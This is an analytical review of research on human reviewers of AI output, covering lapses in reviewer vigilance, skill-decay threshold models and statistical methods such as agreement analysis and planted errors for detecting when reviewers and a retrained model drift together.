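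Models can inherit these misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, recruited 290 people to label images of white blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. Some images came with immediate feedback. People missed more cancerous cells when 20% of these images were cancerous than when 50% were, although the mix of images they labelled for training was the same. In the 20% group, pooled yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and neural networks trained on those labels still missed 24%.

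*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with AI advice, supports the same conclusion. Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters 44 job applications each and told them how accurate their AI was. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time on each application than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. They were also less accurate on a ten-point scale that combined their decision with their confidence. They made fewer correct decisions too, but that difference could have been due to chance. The task lasted about an hour, so the result probably reflects reduced effort rather than lost skill.

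Checking less can also be a sensible choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, the best policy lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts. This rate stays the same however good the model is, until errors become so rare that checking is not worthwhile.

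In the invented loop, such reviewers would leave 0.85 points of error, retraining would add 4 points, and the error would settle at about 4.9%. If they believed the model made a tenth as many errors as it did, the error would settle at about 12.5%. Neither case has a threshold, because reviewers still check more when the model gets worse, but this requires them to notice the change. Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer. It checked more when told the error rate was higher, but it switched abruptly between checking little and checking almost everything.

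### Do people's standards follow what they see?

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people started calling purple dots blue, even when the researchers paid them to stay consistent. In another experiment, people acted as members of a research ethics board. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

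For a threshold, the reverse case matters, in which errors become more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. Similarly, reviewers who see more and more bad drafts might stop objecting to borderline ones. Glickman and Sharot found that people absorbed a neural network's bias into their own judgements, which is also consistent with this.

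This is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its strength. The threshold formula assumes that reviewers catch nothing once half the outputs are wrong. People whose standards shift on ambiguous cases may still reject a plainly wrong drug dose, however often they see one. The experiment with more blue dots also tested how people judge colour, which is very different from professional review.

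Levari's result seems to contradict the research on rare targets, where people become less willing to report a target as targets become rarer. Feedback explains part of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People told after each answer whether they were right called fewer dots blue, while people given no feedback called more dots blue. The researchers suggest that feedback made people notice their false alarms. Without it, people may have noticed only that they were saying "blue" less often and tried to compensate.

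Reviewers rarely get immediate feedback at work because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* points out, a human screener would not be needed if someone already knew the right answer. Everyday review may therefore resemble the experiments without feedback, which makes shifting standards a concern. The kind of task also matters. In the visual-search studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, removing feedback weakened people's reluctance to report rare targets but did not reliably reverse it. Looking for one wrong figure in a long note is more like visual search, while deciding whether a reply is polite enough is more like sorting colours.

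The same reviewers could show both effects, losing concentration when errors are rare and lowering their standards when errors are common. Combining the two formulas gives

c = 0.8 × e/(e + 0.05) × (1 − 2e)

The error then settles at 9.4%, and the threshold is at 43.6%. In this example, the loss of alertness mainly raises the error in ordinary use, and the shift in standards creates the threshold. Studies of rare errors alone can't rule out a threshold, because the threshold depends on how reviewers behave when errors are common.

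### What if the model changes faster than its reviewers?

The formulas so far assume that reviewers adjust before the next retraining, but a model may change much faster than a person's skill. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, while the Polish colonoscopy study compared doctors' performance over periods of three months. Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. In an online study of skin-lesion images, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that people who had seen few targets while receiving feedback remained more reluctant to report targets in the next set of images.

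If reviewers' standards follow the model's quality, adjusting slowly can give them time to correct a faulty release. Suppose they are used to a model with 5.6% error and catch 71% of its errors. The developer then releases a version with 46% error. If reviewers move only 10% of the way toward their new catch rate at each retraining, the error falls to 17% after one round and 8% after three. If they adjusted at once, the error would keep growing.

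Slow adjustment by reviewers can also ruin a good model. Suppose reviewers have worked with a very bad model for so long that they catch nothing, and the developer replaces it with one that has 5.6% error. If the reviewers again adjust by 10% at each retraining, the error climbs to 17% and then falls back. If they adjust by only 1%, the error passes 44% by the thirteenth round and keeps growing. Retraining ten times as often would have about the same effect as this slower adjustment, if each retraining still added 4 points.

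If reviewers' alertness adjusts slowly to the model's error rate, early tests can be too optimistic. Reviewers who are still alert after working with a bad model could keep a new model's error below 6% for the first few rounds, even though it would eventually settle at 8.1%. How quickly alertness adjusts is unknown for most review work, so these examples don't establish how often a developer can safely retrain.

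### What the invented loop leaves out

An overall error rate hides differences between kinds of case. A company would probably withdraw a product that was wrong 44% of the time, long before the error passed the threshold. But a model could be wrong on half of one rare kind of case while its overall error stayed low. If reviewers have come to accept its answers in those cases, the error on them could pass a threshold without anyone noticing.

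The loop also assumes that each correction reduces the next model's error by exactly one error's share, and that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. In a real model, one correction may fix many similar errors or none. The amount of new error may also vary, so a single bad update could push a model over a threshold it would otherwise never reach.

Finally, reviewers are the loop's only source of correction. Suppose complaints or later test results also reveal one in ten of the errors that reviewers miss, however bad the model gets, and the developer corrects these before retraining. When standards follow the model and the highest catch rate is 80%, the threshold then disappears, and the error always returns to 5.4%. Even when half the outputs are wrong and reviewers catch nothing, these outside checks remove 5 percentage points of error per round, while retraining adds only 4.

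## How far can published tipping thresholds be trusted?

Several research groups have published models in which people's skill collapses once an AI becomes good enough or common enough, and some of these models give a number for the threshold. Most describe people who either do a task themselves or hand it to an AI, and who lose skill when they hand it over. Reviewers are in a similar position, because they hand the checking to the AI when they approve a draft unread. But a threshold can apply to training on reviewed output only if the AI in the model also gets worse when its reviewers do.

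### A threshold at 85% of human capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give the most specific number. They track people's skill H, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks D that people delegate to an AI. The AI's capability K is on the same scale as skill and never changes. Skill follows

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly both as beginners and near mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. If everyone delegates the same share, delegation follows

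rate of change of D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People therefore delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate.

As long as K is below 1, these equations have two stable states. People end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything, depending on where they start. The skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues got the figure of 0.85 by simulating 100 people for 200 steps with random variation and looking for the value of K at which final skill dropped most steeply. Average final skill was 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. They explain that chance variation pushes people from one state toward the other before K reaches 1.

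The simulation's starting point also matters. Its people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. The table shows where the switch falls when the printed equations are solved without randomness at the study's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5).

| Starting skill | Starting delegation | AI capability above which skill collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | about 0.75 |
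| 0.95 | 2% | about 0.96 |

Neither value equals 0.85, partly because the printed equations omit the simulation's setting for the range of tasks the AI can do. But the threshold does depend on the people as well as the AI, since an AI with a capability of 0.85 would destroy the first group's skill and leave the second group's intact.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove this for a closely related pair of equations. In their model, both outcomes are stable at every level of AI skill between 0 and 1, so no level separates safe AI from dangerous AI. A better AI moves the boundary between the outcomes so that more starting points lead to lost skill. Each starting point lies exactly on the boundary at some level of AI skill, so each person has their own threshold.

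Huang and Vishnoi also identify what creates the two outcomes. In their model people delegate more when the AI outperforms them, and the lost practice makes the AI outperform them by more. If delegation instead stays fixed at a share p, skill settles at a single level,

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ at 2, someone who delegates half of all tasks ends up with a third of full skill, whatever their skill was at the start. An employer who fixes how much of the work goes to an AI could therefore cost its staff a lot of skill without any tipping. Reviewers still choose how closely to read each draft, however, and that choice could respond to their skill in the way the model assumes.

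### What the data can support

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from studies of four skills. For each, they calculated β = −ln(1 − decline)/time.

| Skill | Decline used | Period | Forgetting rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance after studying with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way without GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
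| Flying without automation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each row has one observation and one adjustable number, so the formula would fit any decline exactly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of the declines are also rough conversions. The 38% for pilots is the share who failed basic tests of awareness, which the researchers treat as a 38% loss of skill. The 30% for navigation comes from a correlation between GPS use and worse spatial memory.

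The simulation uses a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, but Park and colleagues don't say how long a step is. If a step is a week, the 200 steps cover about four years, and if it is a month, nearly 17. So even if the threshold were correct, readers could not tell from it how soon skill would collapse after an AI passed it.

In the main test, Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international school assessment, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation. They used the share of each country's population on the internet as a stand-in for delegation to AI. The fit therefore tests only the skill equation, and not the delegation equation, which the model needs in order to have two stable states and a threshold. The data also end in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect on schools.

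Two simpler types of model fitted the scores slightly better, but Park and colleagues prefer theirs because it has only three parameters, compared with 16 and 30. Their model has a BIC, a measure that penalises each extra parameter, of 521, compared with 547 and 541 for the others (lower is better). But the count of three leaves out the starting level that the skill equation needs for each country. If these levels came from the scores, as they presumably did, counting all 15 would raise the BIC by about 69 to 590, the worst of the three.

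Park and colleagues also estimate where real AI systems stand by dividing each model's scores on four benchmarks by human experts' scores and averaging the results. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 0.86 and GPT-4.1 0.96, which would mean that AI reached the threshold in March 2023. Correcting a disputed bar-exam result lowers GPT-4 to 0.83. Exam scores are also a poor guide to how much of a job people will hand over, which is what K represents in the equations.

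The paper that proposes the model calls its 0.85 threshold a hypothesis and says that existing evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold. The evidence for the decay rates is weaker than this suggests, since each rate rests on a single comparison.

### Is lost skill gone for good?

Park and colleagues also claim that the collapse is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. Their own equation contradicts this. If people stop delegating, D is zero and the forgetting term disappears. The time to climb from no skill to a level H is then

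ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))]/[α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, reaching half of full skill takes about 4.6/α, or 92 steps at the baseline learning rate. Park and colleagues give 1/(αε), or about 2,000 steps, which assumes learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the equation it speeds up as skill grows. Reaching one-tenth of full skill takes about 50 steps, going from there to one half takes 42, and going from one half to nine-tenths takes 43. In a separate analysis in the same paper, they report a recovery time of only 77.8 time units for the same ε.

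Losing the skill takes longer than this. Under full delegation, at the baseline forgetting rate, skill takes about 154 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01. Park and colleagues suggest that recovery would be slower where the institutions that teach a skill have disappeared, which would make ε smaller. But recovery time grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, so making ε a hundred times smaller doubles the time to regain half of full skill, from 4.6/α to 9.2/α.

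In this model, people stay unskilled because they keep delegating. While the AI is available and better than they are, they have no reason to practise. If something forced them to work without it for long enough, they would regain their skill, and could then keep it as long as they delegated little. This is still hysteresis, because making the AI slightly worse would not bring the skill back. But an employer could reverse the loss of skill by requiring practice.

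The equations may also overstate recovery. They assume that people can practise and learn from the results, but a reviewer who has forgotten what an error looks like may need someone else to point errors out.

### When lost skill outweighs the cost of sameness

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) derive the thresholds in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* from their model's equations. In the model, each person works either alone or with an AI, and tends to copy people who are doing better. The payoff from working alone is b·s, where s is the person's skill. The payoff from working with the AI is B − cx, where B is the AI's basic benefit and x is the share of people using it. The model subtracts the term cx because AI-assisted work becomes more alike as more people use AI, and so loses some of its value.

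Skill rises toward 1 in people who work alone and falls toward a floor η in people who use the AI. As use spreads, average skill falls, which makes working alone less attractive. The AI's output also becomes less original, which makes using it less attractive. There can be two stable states only if the loss of skill outweighs the loss of originality by enough:

b(1 − η) − c > 8m

Here m is the rate at which people switch at random. In the main example b is 1, c is 0.25, η is 0 and m is 0.002, so the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016.

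If the AI's benefit B rises slowly from a low value, hardly anyone uses the AI until B reaches 0.925, when almost everyone starts using it and skill collapses. If B then falls, people keep using the AI until B drops to 0.325. Between these two values, the level of AI use depends on how much people were using it before. At a benefit of 0.6, for example, the equations give two stable levels of AI use, about 0.5% and about 99.4%.

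These numbers depend on invented settings, but the condition shows what researchers would need to measure. With c at 0.25, two stable states can exist only if AI users eventually lose more than about 27% of their full skill. The relative fall in the Polish colonoscopy study was 21%, which would be too little if it were the whole long-term loss. But c concerns originality, which hardly matters in a scan report or a reply about a refund, so it may not apply to reviewers. If c is zero, a loss of about 2% is enough.

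The thresholds of 0.925 and 0.325 also rest on the simplifying assumption that everyone who works alone has the population's average skill. When Frigerio and colleagues instead simulated people with individual skills, those who kept working alone stayed skilled, so working alone remained worthwhile for them even when most others had lost the ability. In one such simulation, the thresholds moved to 0.96 and 0.79, and the range between them, where there are two stable states, shrank from 0.60 to 0.17. This range disappeared when skills changed fast enough compared with how often people switched.

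Whether a workforce can get locked in may depend on how often people reconsider their use of AI. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that unused cognitive skills halve within weeks to months. If people switch between working alone and using AI from day to day, everyone's skill stays close to the average and lock-in is strong. If they stick with one way of working for months, lock-in is weaker, but the workforce splits into skilled and unskilled groups, which an average test score would not show.

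As in the model by Park and colleagues, the AI never learns from the people who use it. Its output loses value because there is too much of the same thing, but it stays equally accurate. If its accuracy fell as people lost skill, and people noticed, some would go back to working alone and regain their skill. Leaving out retraining could therefore make lock-in look more likely than it is.

### When people, model and archive all change

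The model in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) does let the AI's quality change. It tracks five quantities: human skill, the AI's skill, the number of questions people ask the AI, the size of a shared archive such as Wikipedia, and the quality of that archive. People and the AI both add to the archive, and a gate, which represents editors and other moderators, keeps out some of the AI's less accurate content. The AI learns from the archive and from human feedback. People learn from the archive and from the AI's answers, and they ask the AI more questions when they know less.

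Nettasinghe and Zhao ran nine simulations with different settings. The table shows seven of them. The gate setting is the accuracy at which half of the AI's content gets in.

| Human contribution rate | AI contribution rate | People learn mainly from | Gate | Feedback strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Archive | 0.5 | 0.03 | Archive and human skill grow |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Archive | 0.8 | 0.03 | Better archive and AI, but a smaller archive |
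| 0.05 | 0.5 | Archive | 0.5 | 0.03 | Archive quality and AI skill fall, human skill stalls |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | AI | 0.5 | 0.03 | Human skill and archive quality stall |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | AI | 0.5 | 0.03 | Human skill, AI skill and archive quality all decline |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | AI | 0.8 | 0.03 | Archive quality levels off, human and AI skill rise |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | AI improves while the archive gets worse |

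One of the other two has no AI, and the archive and human skill grow slowly. In the other, a drop in human skill leads to a burst of questions, the AI's answers flood the archive, and the cycle repeats.

The nine simulations provide no evidence of hysteresis, although Nettasinghe and Zhao describe the boundaries between these patterns as tipping points. All nine began from the same state and differed only in their settings, so they show that different settings lead to different results but not that one setting has two stable outcomes. A smooth change from growth to decline could produce the same table.

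For a study of declining reviewers, the most serious problem is the way the AI learns from feedback. The improvement in each period is proportional to

Q/(Q + 5,000) × (best possible AI skill − current AI skill)

where Q is the volume of questions. More questions always bring the AI closer to the best possible model, however little the people giving the feedback know. And because people with less skill ask more questions, a loss of skill makes the feedback stronger. With the baseline settings, a steady human skill of 40 out of 100 produces a question volume of about 300. If skill settles at 20 instead, the volume is about 810, and the feedback term becomes 2.5 times as strong.

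So in this model, less competent reviewers train the AI faster. This is why the AI keeps improving in the last row of the table, even though people learn from a deteriorating archive. Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that shifting training toward human feedback can prevent model collapse. That conclusion follows from their assumption that feedback is always right, so it gives no reason to expect that feedback from real reviewers who are losing skill would prevent collapse.

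The equations for the archive have a similar gap. Nettasinghe and Zhao write that people with less skill would make poorer contributions, but their equations give human contributions a fixed quality, so skill affects only how much people write. The equations also set the accuracy of the AI's answers equal to the archive's quality multiplied by a number below 1. AI content is therefore always worse than the archive it joins and can only lower the average, so the simulations can't show whether a good AI would improve the archive.

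The claim that a stricter gate can stop the collapse in the fifth row is based on the sixth row, but the sixth row also has different contribution rates. Its human rate is five times as high and its AI rate is 40% lower, so the ratio of AI to human contributions falls from 10 to 1.2. These changes would help the archive even with the old gate. Only the first two rows differ in the gate alone, and there the archive was already growing.

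The gate also measures accuracy perfectly in every simulation. In practice, the people who decide what to admit can lose skill too. A stricter rule might then exclude little, because they could no longer tell which answers met it.

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted part of the model to Wikipedia data from the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They modelled the number of new pages each month, using the number of active editors as a stand-in for human contributions and page views as a stand-in for questions to an AI. After the release, the coefficient for AI contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96, and the coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22.

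But page views count only people who read Wikipedia, and someone who asks a chatbot may not visit it. The fit attributes to AI any new pages that follow readership instead of the number of editors, whatever the cause, and it uses no record of which pages an AI wrote. It also covers only the size of the archive, so it doesn't test whether people lost skill or the AI deteriorated. Nettasinghe and Zhao call it a proof of concept, not a causal test.

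### Which links do the models include?

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models an AI that gets worse as more people use it, but leaves out human skill. People work in pairs and choose between doing their share themselves, giving it to an AI, or doing nothing. In one example, human work costs 2 and AI work costs 1.5, and when both partners do human work, each receives a benefit of 4.5. If the AI deteriorates strongly with use, people switch to it until its poorer output cancels out its lower cost, which happens when half of them use it. Average welfare then falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

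Their model has exactly one stable outcome for each choice of settings, so it has no hysteresis. If the share of people using the AI drops, its quality recovers at once. A real AI trained on poor data would not recover until someone retrained it on better data. Still, the example shows that an AI can get worse through use, and make everyone worse off, without tipping.

Caosun and Aral do the opposite, letting human skill change while the AI stays fixed. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which reuses their equations, someone who uses AI for a constant share u of the work ends up with 1 − u times their full potential skill. A manager chooses u to maximise output over time, giving less weight to later years. The manager can therefore foresee the loss of skill and still choose it for the extra output now.

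Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, defines the threshold by a tool's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1. People rely on the tool more once their competence falls below a set level, and relying on it lowers their competence further. Competence collapses at an availability of about 0.38 for people who never learned the skill and about 0.87 for well-trained people. The second value is close to Park and colleagues' 0.85 but doesn't support it, because their scale measures how capable a tool is, not how available.

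Krakauer also finds that training offers no protection if people can't work out how the tool reaches its answers. The evidence for forgetting is strong, and he cites an analysis of 53 studies in which skills declined steadily over a year without use. He rates the evidence for two stable states as only moderate and indirect. As a direct test, he proposes making a tool more available and then less available to the same people, to see whether their competence returns at the same level of availability at which it was lost.

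Measuring AI progress on a single scale may itself be a mistake. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates how good an AI's work is when it functions from how often it functions. In the paper's model, a firm decides how much to involve a worker whose unaided work is worse than the AI's. That involvement can be greatest when the AI is moderately reliable. If the AI almost never fails, the firm has little reason to keep the worker in practice, and if it fails often, it is hardly worth using. Two AIs with the same average performance could therefore affect workers' skill very differently.

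The table compares the eight models.

| Model | Human skill changes | Reliance on AI depends on skill | AI quality changes | Reviewer skill sets feedback quality | Where it places a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | AI capability, about 0.85 |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | AI benefit, 0.925 rising and 0.325 falling |
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Between growth patterns, no single value |
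| Huang and Vishnoi | Yes | Yes | No | No | Differs with starting skill and reliance |
| Krakauer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Tool availability, 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Caosun and Aral | Yes | Yes | No | No | Between types of AI use |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through the firm's choice | Yes, on a preset path | No | None |
| Baumann and colleagues | No | No | Yes, falls with use | No | Strength of model collapse, without a jump |

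None of the eight models lets reviewers' skill determine the quality of the feedback that trains the AI. Their published thresholds concern people becoming dependent on an AI, so they can't be used to predict when an AI will start to deteriorate because its reviewers have lost skill. In all the models, two stable states can arise when people with less skill rely more on the AI and lose skill by doing so. That is a reason to measure how strong each effect is among reviewers, but not to adopt any of the published thresholds.

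Adding the missing link could make a collapse less likely if reviewers grow more alert as the AI gets worse, or more likely if they let their standards fall with it.

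## Can anyone tell that reviewers and model have drifted together?

Ordinary review already produces three figures: how often reviewers approve the model's outputs, how often they correct them, and how accurate the model looks when their decisions count as the truth. All three look better whether the model has improved or reviewers have stopped noticing its errors.

The table extends the earlier example, in which reviewers never reject a correct output, to a company whose model may have got better or worse since last year. The figures are per 1,000 outputs.

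| | Last year | This year, healthy | This year, unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Corrections | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy judged by reviewers' decisions | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 10 | 160 |

The company sees only the first three rows, which are the same for both versions of this year. The approval rate is 1 − ec, where e is the model's error rate and c is the reviewers' catch rate, so any pair of rates whose product is 4% gives an approval rate of 96%.

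Researchers who evaluate medical tests have a similar problem when they compare a test with an unreliable reference. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes tests that tend to "wrongly agree" with the reference, meaning that when the reference is wrong, the test is more likely to repeat the mistake than to get the right answer. A model compared with reviewers who copy it will also tend to agree with them when they are wrong.

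Simple attention checks may not reveal that reviewers are copying the AI. In the annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people failed 11.6% of the questions that tested whether they understood the task. AI suggestions did not significantly change that rate, but they substantially shifted people's labels. Nearly everyone had agreed on the answers to the check questions beforehand, so people could pass them and still follow the AI on harder items.

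### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A company could have several people label each item and measure how often they agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates as well, without knowing any of the right answers. Their example was the patient record, where several observers may note the same fact differently.

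A simplified version with two possible answers shows why this can work. Suppose rater 1 is right with probability p₁ and rater 2 with probability p₂, whichever answer is true, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement a₁₂ satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to find three accuracies:

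(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, where p is the share of items rater 1 gets right. If raters do better than chance, p is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. It starts from a guess at the true answers, estimates the matrices, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

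The method can be much more accurate than a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.2% of the true labels and a majority vote recovered 81.2%. With five labels, the figures were 94.4% and 87.3%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the method's advantage shrank to about 3 percentage points.

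### When everyone has seen the same suggestion

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes raters' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. Raters who have seen the same AI suggestion break that assumption, because a wrong suggestion misleads several of them at once.

Suppose three raters and an AI are each right 80% of the time on their own. Each rater copies the AI's suggestion on some share of items and judges the rest independently. Each rater's accuracy stays at 80%, but the copying changes the formula's estimate.

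| Share of items copied | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy the formula infers | True accuracy of each rater | True accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 76% | 86% | 80% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 91% | 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The inferred accuracy rises while the majority's labels get worse. The distortion is larger if the company treats the AI as one of the three raters. At 70% copying, the formula gives the AI an accuracy of 99%, because the two people agree with the AI more often than with each other.

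Adding raters doesn't necessarily solve this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which every rater is better than chance, but a method that assumes the raters are independent keeps making errors however many it uses. Occasionally most of the raters give the same wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as strong evidence. In another example, with three raters, the method assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1 even though it uses the correct accuracy for each rater.

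Balasubramanian and colleagues improve on this by modelling how raters' votes depend on one another, and their method beat the older ones on three real datasets. But a company would still have to choose the right model of that dependence. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data equally well yet give different estimates of accuracy. So the company may not be able to tell which model is right from records of agreement alone.

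Asking more people to check the same label has the same weakness. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse repeated inspections of labels by reviewers who may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose unbiased reviewers pass a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time, but a shared bias raises the pass rate for wrong labels to 73%. Ten inspections of a wrong label might then produce seven passes and three failures. Someone who initially gave the label a 50% chance of being correct and treated the inspections as independent would now be 98% sure that it was correct, and further inspections would usually make them surer.

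Someone who allowed for the bias would stay in doubt. If they initially put the chance that the bias was active at 30%, their confidence would settle at 70%, because a correct label and a wrong but favoured one produce the same pattern of passes. Yang and colleagues prove that a fresh label can separate the two, but only if the bias has a different effect on the person who supplies it. This is the argument for having a second person decide without seeing the AI's answer.

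### How many errors does it take?

Measuring the catch rate directly requires a supply of outputs known to be wrong. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, a company needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

errors in each of the two periods it compares. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80 errors. If the model is wrong on 2% of items, those 80 errors are spread over nearly 4,000 ordinary items.

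| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Errors needed per period | Ordinary items, 2% wrong | Ordinary items, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 60% | 80 | 3,900 | 800 |
| 70% | 290 | 14,500 | 2,900 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 54,500 | 10,900 |

Someone would also have to establish the right answer for all of those items, since the errors that matter are the ones reviewers missed. As the model improves, it takes more items to find the same number of errors. These figures are for a whole team, and measuring each reviewer separately takes that many errors per person.

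Planting errors removes most of this work. If a company plants an error in 2% of items, reviewers still handle about 4,000 items before seeing 80 planted errors, but nobody has to work out the correct answer for the rest. Planting errors in 8% of items would cut the total to 1,000. But reviewers would then see errors about five times as often as in normal work, which could make them more watchful.

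### Experts who doubted the AI but changed little

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these changes were clear enough to count. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

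The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones, so they were being selective. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught 51% of undeserved praise but only 40% of undeserved criticism. Dong and colleagues had removed planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, so experts might catch fewer of the errors that take outside knowledge to notice.

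The experts changed their own rating in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted wrong score and in 17% of the 960 cases with a correct one, so a record of changes would barely have distinguished the AI's wrong scores from its right ones. This is partly sensible, because an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to leave an earlier rating alone. The experts' stated agreement with the AI was much more informative, since it was lower for a planted score than for a correct one 77% of the time. In ordinary review, if a reviewer doubted a score but didn't act on the doubt, the training data would record an approval.

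The experts also agreed more with one another when they saw the AI's scores. Where the researchers had not altered those scores, a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The experts' ratings also became more accurate, so the extra agreement was probably justified in this case. But agreement would also have risen if the experts had converged on wrong scores.

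### Forty years of data would not be enough without realism

Real bombs are so rare in baggage that an airport screener could work for forty years without seeing the 80 needed to measure their catch rate. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. But if the planted threats are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high, however many of them a screener sees.

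The system typically adds a threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener must inspect the bag again without it. A company that plants errors in drafts would likewise have to remove them before anyone used the drafts or trained a model on them.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The aim was to find how many images it takes to tell better screeners from worse ones. A rough ranking, with a reliability of 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, required between 93 and 189 images per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.9, which suits decisions about individuals, required between 357 and 728, but screeners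 saw an average of only 345 in half a year.

The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests, so the planted images measured a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted threats. A planted catch rate is therefore safer for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors reviewers catch.

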